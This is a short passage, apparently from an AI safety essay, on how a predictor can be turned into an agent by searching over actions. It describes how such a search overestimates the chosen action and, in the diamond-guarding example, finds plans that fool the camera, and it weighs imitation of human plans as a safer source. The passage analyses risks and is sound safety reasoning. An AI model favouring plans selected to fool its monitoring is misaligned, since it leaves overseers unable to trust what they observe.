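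A user can also easily turn the predictor into an agent by asking how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then taking the action with the highest probability. The more actions the user compares, the more likely the predictor is to have overestimated the chosen one. The AI guarding the diamond has the same weakness, since a search for plans that look good on camera will find plans that fool the camera.

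An imitator might be a safer source of plans than a search, because a search can favour harmful plans that pass the predictor's check. The imitator would propose what a person would plausibly do, and the predictor could check those proposals for harm. They could still be harmful, but they would not have been selected for passing the check. The chess programs made a similar compromise when they searched for strong moves while staying close to Maia's predictions of human play. An agent limited in this way would miss plans that no person would think of, which may be the plans its developers most want.
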